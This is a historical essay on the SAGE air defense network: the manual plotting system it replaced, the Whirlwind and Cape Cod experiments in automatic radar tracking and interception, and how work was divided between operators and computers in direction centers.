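# SAGE air defense and the division of work between operators and computers

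## Air defense by hand and the case for a computer, to 1951

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, was the computer-based air defense network of the United States and Canada, in service from 1958 to the early 1980s. Radars sent their data over telephone lines to buildings called direction centers, each responsible for one sector of the continent. Inside each center, more than a hundred Air Force operators sat at display consoles connected to a large digital computer and shared with it the work of tracking aircraft and directing fighters toward them. MITRE's *The SAGE Story*, a short history by the company that took over the system's engineering, counts 24 direction centers and hundreds of radars at full deployment, and reports that the project cost more than the Manhattan Project.

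The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider worked at Lincoln Laboratory, the part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that designed SAGE. He later proposed "man-computer symbiosis", a close partnership in which people set goals and judge results while computers do the routine work. SAGE is usually seen as his inspiration, although he also used it as an example of what symbiosis was not. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, describes SAGE's computers as assisting human operators, which leaves open how much of the work each did. The division of work is easiest to understand by comparison with the system that SAGE replaced, in which people did nearly all of it.

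### One aircraft through the manual system

In 1950, when an unknown aircraft approached the coast, its echo appeared as a spot of light on a radar operator's screen each time the rotating antenna's beam crossed it. *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a Keesler Technical Training Center textbook for Air Force trainees, describes how the aircraft was then tracked by hand. The operator watched for a moving echo and called out its range and azimuth (its compass bearing from the station) to a plotter, who marked the position on a large vertical board. The plotter added a mark after later sweeps, and the row of marks became the aircraft's track.

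Someone then had to identify the aircraft by comparing its track with the flight plans on file. Meanwhile the station described the track by voice to neighboring stations and to a control center responsible for several sites. If no flight plan matched, the control center could order an airbase to scramble (immediately launch) a fighter, and it told the station when it had. A controller at the station took charge of both the fighter and the target. The controller watched a separate radar screen, got the target's altitude from the operator of a height-finding radar, and guided the pilot toward the target by radio. The Air Force called this ground-controlled interception. FortWiki's *Manual AC&W Operation* notes that most radar sites kept watch out to 200 nautical miles or more, but only selected sites directed fighters.

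Each step in this chain took time because a person had to read, speak, listen or write. An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers five nautical miles in a minute, and one flying at 500 knots covers more than eight, so a mark plotted a minute late on the control center's board was miles behind the bomber. The same steps also reduced accuracy. The operator judged a position by eye, the plotter placed it by hand, and a second plotter at the control center placed it again from a spoken report. People inferred speed and heading from successive marks instead of measuring them directly, so errors in the marks became errors in the course that the controller gave the pilot.

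Plotting by hand caused little trouble with one aircraft on the board. With many, the operator could still call out only one position at a time, and the older marks went out of date while the plotter worked on the newer ones. According to Keesler Technical Training Center, tests indicated that voice-telling and hand plotting would not keep the air picture accurate and current in a large attack.

The best assessment from the time is the *Air Defense Study* (1951) by RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force. Its baseline was the network planned for 1952 and 1953, with 104 fixed radar sites, 75 in the United States and 29 in Canada, all passing data by telephone and plotting it by hand. RAND found that in some regions the teams of tellers and plotters could not handle enough unknown tracks. It also found that the capacity to control interceptors was marginally adequate in some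 regions and inadequate in others.

Identification was worse. Many friendly aircraft failed to keep to their flight plans, and over the interior of the country there were too many plans and tracks for the stations to match. Sending a fighter to look was also unreliable, since the pilot might see nothing useful at night or in cloud, and the Soviet TU-4 bomber closely resembled the American B-29. Air defense commanders had so little confidence in the results that the rules of engagement ignored them. A fighter could fire only on an aircraft that was manifestly hostile in intent, that had committed a hostile act, or that carried Soviet markings and had arrived without prior arrangement. RAND observed that an attacker could get around the last rule by painting over the markings.

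RAND judged the manual system less harshly than some later sources did. IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central* (1959), the manual for the SAGE computers the company built, calls the system "completely inadequate" against faster aircraft and missiles. RAND, which had no machine to sell, thought that simple optical and electronic aids, along with realistic exercises against large numbers of bombers, would improve the system within a few years. Its findings support a narrower claim than IBM's, that the manual system worked for small numbers of aircraft at high altitude but could not be counted on against a mass raid.

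### Low-flying bombers and many radars

Low-flying aircraft made the problem much harder. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a radar on the ground cannot detect an aircraft below its horizon. The distance to the radar horizon, in nautical miles, is about 1.23 times the square root of the aircraft's height in feet. A bomber at 30,000 feet comes into view more than 200 miles away, one at 5,000 feet at about 87 miles, and one at 200 feet at about 17. The area a single radar can cover grows with the square of that distance, so it is proportional to the target's height. Covering the same territory at 200 feet therefore takes about twenty-five times as many radars as at 5,000 feet.

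RAND judged that the conventional network gave passable cover only above about 5,000 feet. It estimated that TU-4s on one-way missions could come in as low as 200 feet by day and about 1,500 feet by night. It concluded that a low attack was the most likely kind, but wanted flight tests of how well crews could navigate and bomb from such heights. For 1953 it assumed about 100 atomic bombs, which could destroy five to ten million homes if they were aimed at cities and met no defense.

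In the meantime, detecting low-flying aircraft over land depended on the Ground Observer Corps, civilian volunteers who watched the sky and telephoned their sightings to filter centers, where others plotted them by hand. RAND called the Corps "completely incapable" of supplying accurate data fast enough for close control of interceptors.

The alternative was to fill the gaps with many small radars, but the plotting room would have struggled to combine their reports. Radars close enough together to leave no gaps see many of the same aircraft. If two of them each report ten aircraft, the plotting room receives twenty positions, each with its own error and delay, and someone has to decide which of a hundred possible pairings are one aircraft seen twice before the next sweep arrives. RAND considered putting people at each small radar to sort the echoes and telephone the results, but preferred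 equipment that would compress the data and send it to a larger radar automatically, mainly because it needed far fewer people and so cost much less. According to IBM, the computer and its transmission equipment made a large number of gap-filling radars usable by cutting the delays in handling data.

### From Valley's committee to Lincoln Laboratory

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and President Truman announced the test on September 23. Until then, strategic and tactical forces had priority over air defense in the postwar military budget, according to *The Birth of SAGE 1951-1958*, a history by the Air Force's Air Defense Command (ADC). The history also records that a 75-station radar network had been approved by the end of 1950.

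George Valley, an associate professor of physics at MIT, thought that more stations of the same kind would not be enough. As a member of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, he had arranged to visit a radar station. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's own history, he found equipment left over from the war and operators with minimal training in air defense. He raised his concerns in a letter dated November 8, 1949. By mid-December the Air Force had organized the Air Defense Systems Engineering Committee, a group of eight scientists chaired by Valley, which met weekly from January 20, 1950.

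Valley's committee identified the low-altitude problem more than a year before RAND published on it. A bomber flying high over the Arctic could detect a ground radar before the radar detected it, and could then drop beneath the beam. The bomber had to fly low for only about a tenth of its journey, so it lost little range. The committee saw no remedy except placing ground radars close together, which left the engineering questions of how to send the data from all of them to one place and how to analyze it there in real time.

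John Harrington, at the Air Force's Cambridge Research Laboratory, had already built an answer to the first, a device that turned radar signals into digital code for transmission over telephone lines. The second was harder. When Valley telephoned computer manufacturers, they took him for a crackpot. Then a colleague, Jerome Wiesner, told him that MIT was building a suitable machine and that its sponsor was about to drop it.

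This was Whirlwind, the work of a group under the engineer Jay Forrester. According to Redmond and Smith's *Project Whirlwind* (1975), it began in 1944 as a plan by the Navy and MIT to build a cockpit simulator that could imitate many kinds of aircraft. Navy planners wanted one adjustable trainer instead of a new one for every model, and the MIT engineers wanted to learn how an unbuilt design would handle by having a pilot "fly" it. The simulator had to respond to the pilot at once, so it needed a computer that could keep pace with outside events. The group never built the simulator, but it went on to build the computer. Redmond and Smith report that admirers credited the group with advancing computer technology by a decade, while critics said that it spent some five million dollars of public money in five years on a machine without a practical mission, and that only a national military crisis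 rescued the project.

When Valley found it, Whirlwind had five words of working memory and 27 words of programmable read-only memory. That was enough for a trial in September 1950, in which it received radar data by telephone line. The first computer-tracked interceptions followed in 1951. In December 1950 the Air Force asked MIT to set up a laboratory for air defense. James Killian, MIT's president, was reluctant to take on another large military project and asked for a study first. The study, Project Charles, ran from February to August 1951 with 28 scientists, 11 of them from MIT. Licklider took part. The final report, as quoted by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, endorsed the Valley committee's centralized system, with "a high-speed electronic digital computer" to coordinate it. The new laboratory, at first called Project Lincoln, began that summer and had more than 300 employees by September.

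Outside MIT, whether to use a digital computer was still undecided. In October 1951 RAND called Project Lincoln promising but listed four rival programs built around analog equipment, which represents quantities by voltages or mechanical positions instead of numbers. It advised the Air Force to continue both the digital and analog approaches until each had produced enough equipment for operational trials.

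### Function allocation and the Fitts list

Anyone putting a computer into a plotting room must decide which jobs it will take over. Specialists in human factors, the study of fitting equipment and tasks to human abilities and limits, call this function allocation. HFES, their U.S. professional society, describes a procedure in which designers start from the output the system must produce, work backward to the functions needed to produce it, and then predict whether people or automation will perform each function more reliably and economically.

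The founding text on the subject appeared in March 1951, while Project Charles was in session. It concerned civil aviation. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, were ten psychologists writing for the Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the country's future air traffic control. Their task was to propose a program of research, and to do so they had to guess what people would be doing in such a system. They described four possibilities:

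- fully automatic control, with no human operators;
- automatic control with people as monitors;
- semi-automatic control, in which people perform certain critical functions and machinery does most of the work;
- control mainly by people, with machines to analyze, transmit and display the data.

To help choose among these, they compared what people and the machines of the day could do. Later writers call the result the Fitts list, after its editor, Paul Fitts of Ohio State University.

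| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing many different things at once |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
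| Reasoning inductively, from cases to principles | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Exercising judgment | |

The summary at the front of the report lists speed and power separately, which gives the two columns the same number of entries. The psychologists admitted that some entries rested on experiments and others were "little better than informed opinions". As evidence that humans respond slowly, they cited measurements made in flight, in which blindfolded and disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin a correction after suddenly being shown their instruments. Their evidence that people might handle an overload better than machines came mainly from reports about telephone exchanges in disasters, when automatic equipment failed completely and human operators were thought able to get at least some calls through. They also warned that nobody could foresee what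 machines might later do.

Fitts and colleagues disagreed with the many engineers who assumed that, as equipment became automatic, people would watch over it and step in when it failed. They thought people poorly suited to this role. Long stretches with little to do make operators bored and inattentive, and sometimes put them to sleep. Yet someone who must take over in an emergency needs to know the traffic situation at that moment and shortly before, and passive watching is among the worst ways to keep up with it. The report recommended giving people active work and having machines monitor them, for example by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, chairman of the sponsoring committee, warned in the foreword that readers might dispute this. The report listed it as a hypothesis to test, perhaps in power plants or at military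 lookout posts, where people already worked as monitors.

Applied to the manual air defense system, the list gives a plausible plan for SAGE. Calling out positions, plotting them and passing them on were repetitive jobs that required storing information briefly, and finding a course to the target was computation. Picking a faint echo out of clutter required perception, and deciding what to do about a doubtful aircraft required judgment. No known source shows that SAGE's designers worked from the list. The report and SAGE's eventual name both use the word "semi-automatic", but this is weak evidence of a connection, because the Air Force was already using the word for an interception-control program unconnected with MIT.

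The closest link between the two groups is their shared subject, air traffic control. Israel (1952) worked on it at MIT's Digital Computer Laboratory, the home of Whirlwind, in *The Application of a High-Speed Digital Computer*, a thesis dated May 1951, two months after the psychologists' report. The two groups were therefore working on the same problem at about the same time, but this doesn't show that either borrowed from the other. The timing also counts against the list as the origin of SAGE's basic design, because Valley's committee had settled on a central computer for the radar data, and had tried the idea out with Whirlwind, six months before the list appeared.

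## The Cape Cod experiments, 1950 to 1954

After Project Charles, Whirlwind's first trials with radar data grew into a working model of one air defense sector in eastern Massachusetts, which Lincoln Laboratory called the Cape Cod System. C. Robert Wieser, one of the engineers in charge, described the system in March 1953 to an audience about to see it demonstrated. His talk, *Cape Cod System and Demonstration* (Wieser, 1953), listed four purposes: to work out how a system could follow many aircraft at once, try new components, supply specifications for an air defense computer, and test the whole idea with live radar and real aircraft.

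The laboratory wanted experience early, so it used whatever equipment it could get. The main radar, at Bedford, was about ten years old, and its data link could pass on only a small fraction of what the radar detected. Two smaller radars, at Rockport and Scituate, also sent data to Whirlwind in Cambridge. That summer the laboratory planned to replace the Bedford set with a radar the Air Force was already using at North Truro, on Cape Cod. All the data came in over telephone lines, so engineers could record a flight on magnetic tape and replay it to test a program without sending up another aircraft.

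### Following aircraft from scan to scan

A search radar reports each aircraft once per turn of its antenna. The computer therefore receives separate positions, called returns, with no label showing which aircraft produced each one. Track-while-scan is the method of joining returns into tracks. Wieser described it as a fixed sequence of steps that Whirlwind carried out automatically.

The program began by putting every return on one map. A radar measures range and azimuth, so an aircraft at range r and azimuth θ is r sin θ miles east of the radar and r cos θ miles north of it. Adding the radar's own position gives coordinates that all the radars share. But the radar measures range along a slanting line up to the aircraft, which is longer than the distance over the ground, and the difference matters at short distances. An aircraft at 30,000 feet with a slant range of ten nautical miles is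 8.7 nautical miles away over the ground.

D. Goldenberg, who studied these errors for the project, found that the Pythagorean correction (the square root of slant range squared minus height squared) was accurate to about 0.05 percent at 256 miles (MIT Digital Computer Laboratory, *Air Defense Biweekly, January 30, 1953*). Converting positions from several radars to one flat map was harder. Two weeks later, Goldenberg warned that ignoring the curvature terms could misplace an aircraft by about a mile at long range (MIT Digital Computer Laboratory, *Air Defense Biweekly Report, February 13, 1953*). An error that large could make one aircraft tracked by two radars appear as two.

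Next the program matched returns to tracks by looking for a return near the position it had predicted for each aircraft. The Bedford radar sometimes produced two returns from one aircraft, and in January 1953 the program for following sixteen aircraft sometimes tracked such an aircraft twice, an error a person would have noticed at once. Its programmers had designed it to avoid this. They wrote a display program to show the extra returns, found that their first test for duplicates was too narrow, and widened it from one nautical mile of range to two.

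Once a return had a track, the program used it to correct the track's position and speed. It did not simply move the aircraft to the new return, because every return contains some error. It moved the track part of the way, by a fraction called a gain:

- smoothed position = predicted position + position gain × (return − predicted position)
- new speed = old speed + speed gain × (return − predicted position), with speed in miles per scan

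This example uses made-up gains and assumes motion along a single line. The radar scans every 15 seconds and the track's speed is 480 knots, so the aircraft should move 2 nautical miles per scan. The program predicts a position of mile 10.0, and the return comes in at mile 10.6. With a position gain of 0.5, the smoothed position is 10.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 10.3. With a speed gain of 0.2, the new speed is 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.12 miles per scan, or about 509 knots. The next predicted position is therefore 10.3 + 2.12 = 12.42. If no return arrives near that point, the program can continue the track at the same speed and heading, which is called dead reckoning.

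High gains make the track follow a turning aircraft quickly but also make it follow the radar's errors, while low gains give a steadier track that lags behind a turn. The laboratory's engineers varied one smoothing constant between 1/16 and 1/4 in a program that tracked one aircraft with two radars, and MIT Digital Computer Laboratory's *Group 61 Bi-Weekly, April 25, 1952* (1952) describes the results as about equally good across that range.

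Wells (1953), in *The Application of Statistical Filter Design to a Particular Problem*, worked out what the best gains would be in a hypothetical case. Engineers had long used this kind of correction, but Wells believed that nobody had derived it rigorously before. The derivation assumes that the radar's errors and the aircraft's accelerations both follow normal distributions, and it gives gains that change as returns accumulate. For an aircraft flying perfectly straight, the gains after n returns are:

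- position gain = (4n − 2) / (n(n + 1))
- speed gain = 6 / (n(n + 1))

After two returns both gains equal 1, because the program has only those two returns to work from. After ten they have fallen to about 0.35 and 0.05, and they keep falling toward zero as further returns make the estimated line more certain. In Wells's example of an aircraft that may turn, with large accelerations, the gains settled after about four returns, and smoothing reduced the variance of the position error by only about 15 percent. The predicted position was then about 2.4 times as uncertain as a fresh return. A bomber that kept turning would therefore be hard to follow even with the best possible filter of this kind. The program would have to search a wider area for the bomber's next return and would be more likely to pick up the wrong one.

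### Steering the interceptor

With smoothed tracks for a target and a fighter, the computer could calculate a collision course, the heading that would bring both aircraft to the same point at the same time. Suppose, again for illustration, that a bomber is 40 nautical miles due north of a fighter and flying east at 300 knots, and the fighter flies at 500 knots. If they meet after t hours, the fighter's path is the long side of a right triangle whose other sides are 40 and 300t:

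(500t)² = 40² + (300t)²

This gives t = 0.1 hours, or six minutes. The fighter must fly 50 miles on a heading about 37 degrees east of north. A pilot who kept the fighter's nose pointed at the bomber would follow a curve and take longer. The calculation depends on good tracking. A 29-knot error in the bomber's speed, the size of the correction in the earlier example, moves the meeting point almost three miles in six minutes.

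In the March demonstration, the computer displayed the heading as a number, and someone read it to the pilot by radio telephone. According to Wieser, earlier experiments had sent headings over an automatic data link directly into an experimental autopilot on the aircraft, so that the computer steered the fighter. F. A. Webster, who was studying communications for the project, drew on an Air Force report showing that a reasonably limited code could cover all the messages in simulated ground-controlled interceptions. Webster thought such a code would shorten radio messages, reduce mistakes, and show what fully automating the pilot's part would require.

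The last stage of an attack was less suited to automation. C. A. Zraket, one of the programmers, reported in February 1953 that if the target maneuvered during the fighter's final turn, some kind of human monitoring and intervention seemed necessary to keep the interception from breaking down completely. The interception program already stopped sending headings over the data link when the two aircraft came within a mile and a half of each other, although an operator could restart the transmission with a switch.

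Measuring an aircraft's height also depended on people. Whirlwind calculated where a height-finding radar should point, but people telephoned the instructions to the radar's crew, who reported the height by voice. J. J. Cahill, who ran the first test of this arrangement at Scituate, called it surprisingly efficient and accurate.

### Starting a track

Everything described so far assumes that a track already exists. In the Cape Cod System, either an operator or the program could start a track by deciding that certain radar returns came from a new aircraft.

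An operator used a light gun, a photocell device held over a spot on the display screen. The computer drew the items on the screen one after another, so the photocell's pulse when the spot lit up identified the item the operator meant. A selector switch determined whether the pulse meant "start tracking" or, at another setting, that the aircraft was an interceptor. Operators could also point the light gun at a track to display its position, speed and heading as numbers.

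H. H. Seward, another programmer, proposed a further aid for operators trying to pick out faint aircraft. The computer would enlarge a small area of the map, store its returns for three to six scans and replay them quickly, so that a moving aircraft would stand out. After the operator pointed to one return, the program would match it with returns from later scans and start the track with a known speed and heading. The proposal relied on the operator to perceive the pattern and the computer to store it, a division of work broadly consistent with the Fitts list.

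To initiate tracks automatically, the program stored every return that did not fit an existing track and started a new track when two such returns within five consecutive scans could have come from one aircraft. Wieser called this criterion arbitrary. Clutter, meaning unwanted echoes from hills, waves, rain and ships, could also meet it and start false tracks. The table gives the chance that this rule, and a three-return rule for comparison, would start a track within five scans, assuming that returns appear independently from one scan to the next and in positions the program would accept as one aircraft.

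| How often the radar gets a return | Two returns in five scans | Three returns in five scans |
|---|---|---|
| Nine scans in ten | over 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Half of all scans | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| One scan in ten | 0.08 | 0.01 |

If the program required two returns within five scans, it would usually find an aircraft that the radar detected only half the time. But a hundred patches of clutter that each appeared in a tenth of the scans would also produce about eight false tracks, enough to fill half the places in a program that could follow sixteen aircraft. Requiring three returns would remove most of the false tracks but miss half of the faint aircraft. No rule of this kind can exclude a hillside that reflects the beam on nearly every scan, because it produces returns as consistently as an easily detected aircraft.

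The first flight test of automatic initiation took place on January 23, 1953. The program was supposed to pick up a fighter as it took off, while a second aircraft observed. The program had faults, and the observing aircraft flew high enough for the program to start a track on it instead. A week later the engineers telephoned the airbase directly and did without the observing aircraft, and the program correctly picked up two takeoffs.

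In the March demonstration, operators started tracks by light gun in one part of the area and the program started them in another. Wieser gave no reason for the division in his talk and did not mention clutter. The manual zones may have been the ones with the worst clutter, and the project's progress reports make this explanation plausible. R. L. Walquist visited the manual radar station at North Truro in April 1952 and found that heavy ground clutter, along with weak echoes from ships, made it hard for operators there to pick up aircraft. That month P. R. Bagley tried to remove clutter from Whirlwind's data by program, and found that discarding everything from the region around Mount Monadnock gave only a moderate improvement. But the system was also built for comparing methods, and its designers may have wanted to show both methods in one demonstration.

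To deal with permanent clutter, the engineers had a person decide in advance which parts of the radar map to keep from the computer. They placed a photocell in front of a radar screen and covered the cluttered areas, so that the photocell did not detect the echoes there and the equipment did not pass them on. Early in 1953 they tested a small version on data from Scituate, using grease pencil, yellow filter material and black tape, and it consistently blocked the covered returns. The mask also hid any aircraft over a covered area, so its track had to continue by dead reckoning.

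### Decisions for people, routine for the computer

In Wieser's summary, people decide and improvise, and the computer does the routine work under their supervision. Improvisation was also on the human side of the Fitts list, which Wieser did not cite, and Licklider's later formula for symbiosis divides the work similarly. In the demonstration, the decisions were mostly small and specific. People chose which returns to track in the manual zone, which aircraft were targets and which were interceptors, and what to display. The computer sent each kind of information along a separate cable, so operators could change the display quickly by switching among the cables at the console.

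Supervision was difficult because the computer worked faster than anyone could advise it. In January 1953, J. Levenson, who was designing a display for an operator called the track monitor, explained that by the time the program detected trouble, it was usually too late for a person to think about it and reply. Levenson therefore had the program act immediately and notify the monitor, who could correct the action if it was wrong. If two aircraft crossed and their tracks exchanged identities, the monitor could change the numbers back with the light gun. If the program lost an aircraft, the monitor could find it and restart the track under its old identity. When an aircraft entered clutter, the program would dead-reckon it one scan at a time, but a monitor who saw more clutter ahead could order dead reckoning for a fixed number of scans.

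Fitts and his colleagues had warned that people are poor monitors of automatic equipment. Levenson's design partly met this objection, because a warning on the screen drew the monitor's attention to one track and gave the monitor something to do about it. The design helped less with mistakes that the program failed to detect. If two crossing tracks exchanged identities and the program detected nothing unusual, no warning appeared and the monitor had to notice the error unaided. Levenson had not yet finished the program and expected the final choice of displays and actions to depend on how much computing time the program needed.

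### The flight tests

The number of aircraft that Whirlwind could follow grew quickly. In April 1952 S. Knapp's program tracked ten aircraft at once, as long as no more than four were in the same sector of the radar's sweep. By March 1953 the demonstration program could track sixteen. On January 27, 1953, after four cancellations, the laboratory recorded a "maximum effort" test with more than ten aircraft, three radars and three radio frequencies. The recordings included good crossing tracks, which the programmers needed to test the matching step, though the Rockport radar produced excessive clutter.

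Controlling several interceptions at once was harder. The laboratory was due to lose the Bedford radar in mid-May 1953 and hurried to fly as many tests as possible before then. The MIT Digital Computer Laboratory's *Air Defense Biweekly Report, May 8, 1953* includes a log of the results.

| Date in 1953 | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 28 | Two Navy fighters against two B-25 bombers at once | Recorded passes about 1½ miles and 1 mile from the target |
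| April 29 | One aircraft against a maneuvering target | Passed 500 yards from the target; a computer alarm ended a second run |
| May 4 | One fighter on a straight-line interception, flown as a demonstration | Target passed 200 yards behind the fighter |
| May 6 | Four fighters against four targets at once | Abandoned |

The laboratory called the April 28 test successful. Wieser described the computer's job as mid-course guidance, which brings the fighter near enough for its pilot to finish the attack. A mile could be close enough in clear daylight, when a pilot can see a B-25 at that distance, but at night or in cloud the pilot would have needed a radar in the fighter. The single interceptions were considerably more accurate.

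The failure on May 6 involved both the equipment and the people using it. The targets were about 90 miles off the coast, where tracking was poor. The light guns did not work properly, and bad radio contact made it hard to tell the aircraft apart. By the time the operators had identified all the targets, the Navy jets were low on fuel and had to go home. D. R. Israel, who reported on the tests, thought the program had worked correctly and described the causes as relatively minor. That was a fair account of the software, but the test was less reassuring about the division of work. Two of the problems arose where people had to tell the computer what it was tracking, and the delay used up the fuel needed for the interceptions. Lost time was not unusual. In those two weeks the laboratory scheduled 20 hours of Whirlwind's time for flight tests, used 11, and gave back the other nine because of cancellations.

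These trials used separate programs for tracking and interception, each written for one or two purposes. The complete system was to combine them, with a room of Air Force operators at consoles. The MIT Digital Computer Laboratory's *Air Defense Biweekly Report, January 16, 1953* states that Lincoln Laboratory had decided it must demonstrate its proposed system to the Air Force by September. The schedule was tight, and C. W. Watt, who worked on it, said in February that the equipment would be ready in time if everybody did everything right the first time.

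The engineers first tried to run the tracking and weapons-direction sections together on live data in the two weeks before October 9, 1953 (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, *Biweekly Report, October 9, 1953*, 1953). The equipment was considerably more reliable over the following two weeks (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, *Biweekly Report, October 23, 1953*, 1953).

An enlarged version, the 1954 Cape Cod System, followed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Biweekly Report for May 21, 1954* (1954) records that engineers were still sending out equipment specifications for it that month. Testing continued well after 1954, and *Test Program for 1954 Cape Cod System* (Boehmer and Wieser, 1955) reported on the state of the test program in July 1955. A month earlier, a committee on SAGE testing had suggested putting one central source in charge of planning, maintaining, operating and evaluating the system.

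The commitment to a central digital computer for SAGE came before most of the evidence from the Cape Cod experiments. In May 1953, before the complete Cape Cod system had run, MIT and IBM engineers were already designing Whirlwind II, the production computer that became SAGE's AN/FSQ-7, and IBM was assigning staff to the Cape Cod group to coordinate the two projects. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Biweekly Report for January 1, 1954* (1954) shows that by the start of that year the laboratory had chosen an engineer to represent its computer division in planning the prototype's consoles. Keesler Technical Training Center describes Cape Cod as a 32-track model whose results were "so impressive" that the Air Force decided to adopt the whole proposed system. That account of cause and effect is too simple, although the experiments did shape SAGE and may well have persuaded the Air Force to pay for all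 of it.

### Similar equipment in civil aviation

The Cape Cod flight log usually describes tracking in words such as "good" or "poor", so it is hard to tell how often the program lost an aircraft. Trials of similar aids for civil air traffic control give a rough idea of how other equipment performed. VOLSCAN, a system for guiding arriving aircraft toward a landing, kept 56 percent of the targets it acquired until the delivery point, where its part in the approach ended. In 1957, tests of another aid, the SRS-1, showed that automatic tracking was impractical without human help.

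Cape Cod had a far more powerful computer and a different task, so neither result applies to it directly. But both suggest that Levenson's track monitor was more than a precaution for an early experiment. Four years after Wieser's talk, engineers working on a related problem still could not leave tracking to the equipment.

### Whether SAGE was first

Whether SAGE was the first system of its kind, as histories of computing often say, depends on how that kind is defined. The Royal Navy began developing its Comprehensive Display System in the late 1940s. Operators marked aircraft on their radar screens with a joystick and kept the marks up to date, and the equipment stored the positions and showed the combined picture to everyone who needed it. The system went to sea in the aircraft carrier HMS *Victorious* in 1958, the year SAGE entered service, so it gave a roomful of operators a shared electronic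 picture of many tracks at least as early as SAGE did. But it relied on analog circuits, and its operators did the tracking that Whirlwind did by program.

Canada's DATAR (Digital Automated Tracking and Resolving) was a digital system that the Royal Canadian Navy and Ferranti Canada tested on Lake Ontario in 1953 with two ships and a shore station. Operators entered radar contacts with a trackball, and digital radio links combined the contacts into one picture for all participants. The navy never put DATAR into service. Its trials came after Whirlwind's first radar trials of 1950 and 1951 but before SAGE was operational.

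SAGE therefore has no good claim to the first shared electronic display or the first digital exchange of a tactical picture between sites. It has a much stronger, though narrower, claim to be the first operational air defense network whose digital computers automatically tracked aircraft with data from many radars and calculated how to intercept them.

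## Who did what in a direction center, 1955 to 1958

Between the Cape Cod trials and the opening of the first direction center, Lincoln Laboratory put in writing how work would be divided between operators and the computer. The Air Force planned to run about thirty centers on the same basic program, and each crew had to know what the program would do and what they had to do themselves. The division therefore had to be more stable than in an experimental system, where it could change from week to week.

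In his memoir *The SAGE Air Defense System*, Jacobs (1986), one of the project's managers, dates the Red Book, the plan that defined the whole system, to March 1955. The engineers then took each function in turn and wrote an operational specification, followed by a mathematical one. According to the laboratory's *Biweekly Report* of July 29, 1955, they and Air Defense Command representatives discussed early drafts on radar inputs and on starting tracks. The *Biweekly Report* of September 9, 1955 lists automatic tracking and track monitoring as separate specifications, so monitoring the program was a separate job from starting tracks.

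The *Biweekly Report* of November 18, 1955 also mentions comments and suggestions from D. B. Yntema, of the laboratory's Group 36, on the specification for directing interceptors. The *Biweekly Report* of December 30, 1955 says the engineers were preparing a statement that, once reviewed, would specify "the level of skill required of the DC [direction center] operators".

James Wong, who went from RAND to Lincoln in 1955 to work on the programs, recalled in Earnest, Wong and Edwards's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a public talk, that the specifications were vague and incomplete, and that three programmers would read them in three ways. They were also secret or confidential, which made them hard to obtain. The programmers had to help make them more precise before writing any code, so they too helped decide who did what. Tests of a complete experimental sector began in December 1956,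 and the first operational center opened at McGuire Air Force Base, New Jersey, in July 1958.

### The computer and the crew

The best description from the time is *Sage* (Everett, Zraket and Benington, 1957), written by three people who had helped to build the system. Robert Everett had done the logical design of Whirlwind, Zraket had been one of the Cape Cod programmers, and Benington worked for the System Development Corporation, the RAND offshoot that took over the programming.

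The direction center's computer, the AN/FSQ-7, filled the second floor of the building. It contained almost 60,000 vacuum tubes and carried out about 75,000 instructions a second. The air defense program was 75,000 instructions long, and each instruction filled one 32-bit word. The fast magnetic-core memory held only 8,192 words, so at most about a ninth of the program could fit at once, even with no space left for data. The rest stayed on twelve rotating magnetic drums, which held about 150,000 words in all, and a short control program copied each block into core memory when its turn came. A word could also hold two 16-bit numbers, so a single sequence of instructions could work out an aircraft's east-west and north-south positions together.

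Each routine ran at least once a minute, and many ran every few seconds. The timing was fixed, so when traffic was light the control program waited for the clock before starting the next routine. Wong, who worked on this control program, described a 15-second cycle, matched to the radar's sweep and divided into three five-second parts. In the same talk, the historian Paul Edwards said the first operational program had about a quarter of a million lines, more than three times the 1957 figure. He may have included test and support programs.

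Each direction center had two computers, because a sector whose computer stopped had no air defense. One ran the air battle while the other stood by, receiving changes in the air picture from the active machine several times a minute. Everett and colleagues wrote that operators would hardly notice when the two switched roles.

Most of the crew of more than a hundred sat at consoles on the fourth floor, with up to 50 in a single room. The fullest list of their posts is from a few years later. Air Training Command's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7* (1966), a text for trainee computer repairmen, puts a sector commander and staff in a command post, with a senior director below them in charge of three branches:

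- Air surveillance had the greatest variety of posts. They included radar mappers, track monitors and their supervisors, height technicians, and manual data technicians, who entered information that arrived by telephone or teletype.
- Identification had one officer and two technicians.
- Weapons had a senior weapons director and several weapons directors, each supervising up to five intercept directors. Every intercept director worked with a technician.

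The main posts had probably changed little since the first centers opened. *NORAD Breeds Electronic Watchdog* (Hemphill, 1959), an article in *Canadian Aviation*, uses the same titles for the identification officer and most of the weapons posts.

The small identification branch shows how much the center relied on its program. Hemphill counts more than 35,000 scheduled flights a day in Canada and the United States, and 29 planned sectors. That comes to about 1,200 flights per sector per day, or 50 an hour, even if no flight crossed from one sector to another. Three people could look up flight plans at that rate around the clock only if the program handled the ordinary flights and left them the doubtful ones.

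### Screens, switches and light guns

Each operator sat in front of a 19-inch screen, the situation display, which showed a map of all or part of the sector. Letters, numbers and lines on the map stood for aircraft, boundaries and predicted points of interception. A second screen, four or five inches across, showed text such as the weather at several airbases.

The Air Force film *In Your Defense*, whose narration Earnest and colleagues reproduce, explains the symbols an intercept director saw beside a group of fighters. "I" meant interceptor and "G" meant good tracking. The numbers 1 and 2 identified the weapons director and the intercept director responsible, and a line showed the fighters' heading.

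The computer generated about 200 types of display, with up to 20,000 characters, 18,000 points and 5,000 lines in total. The display equipment redrew everything every two and a half seconds from a table on a magnetic drum, but the picture changed only when the central computer rewrote part of the table. With a 15-second cycle, a screen could show the same position six times before a new one replaced it.

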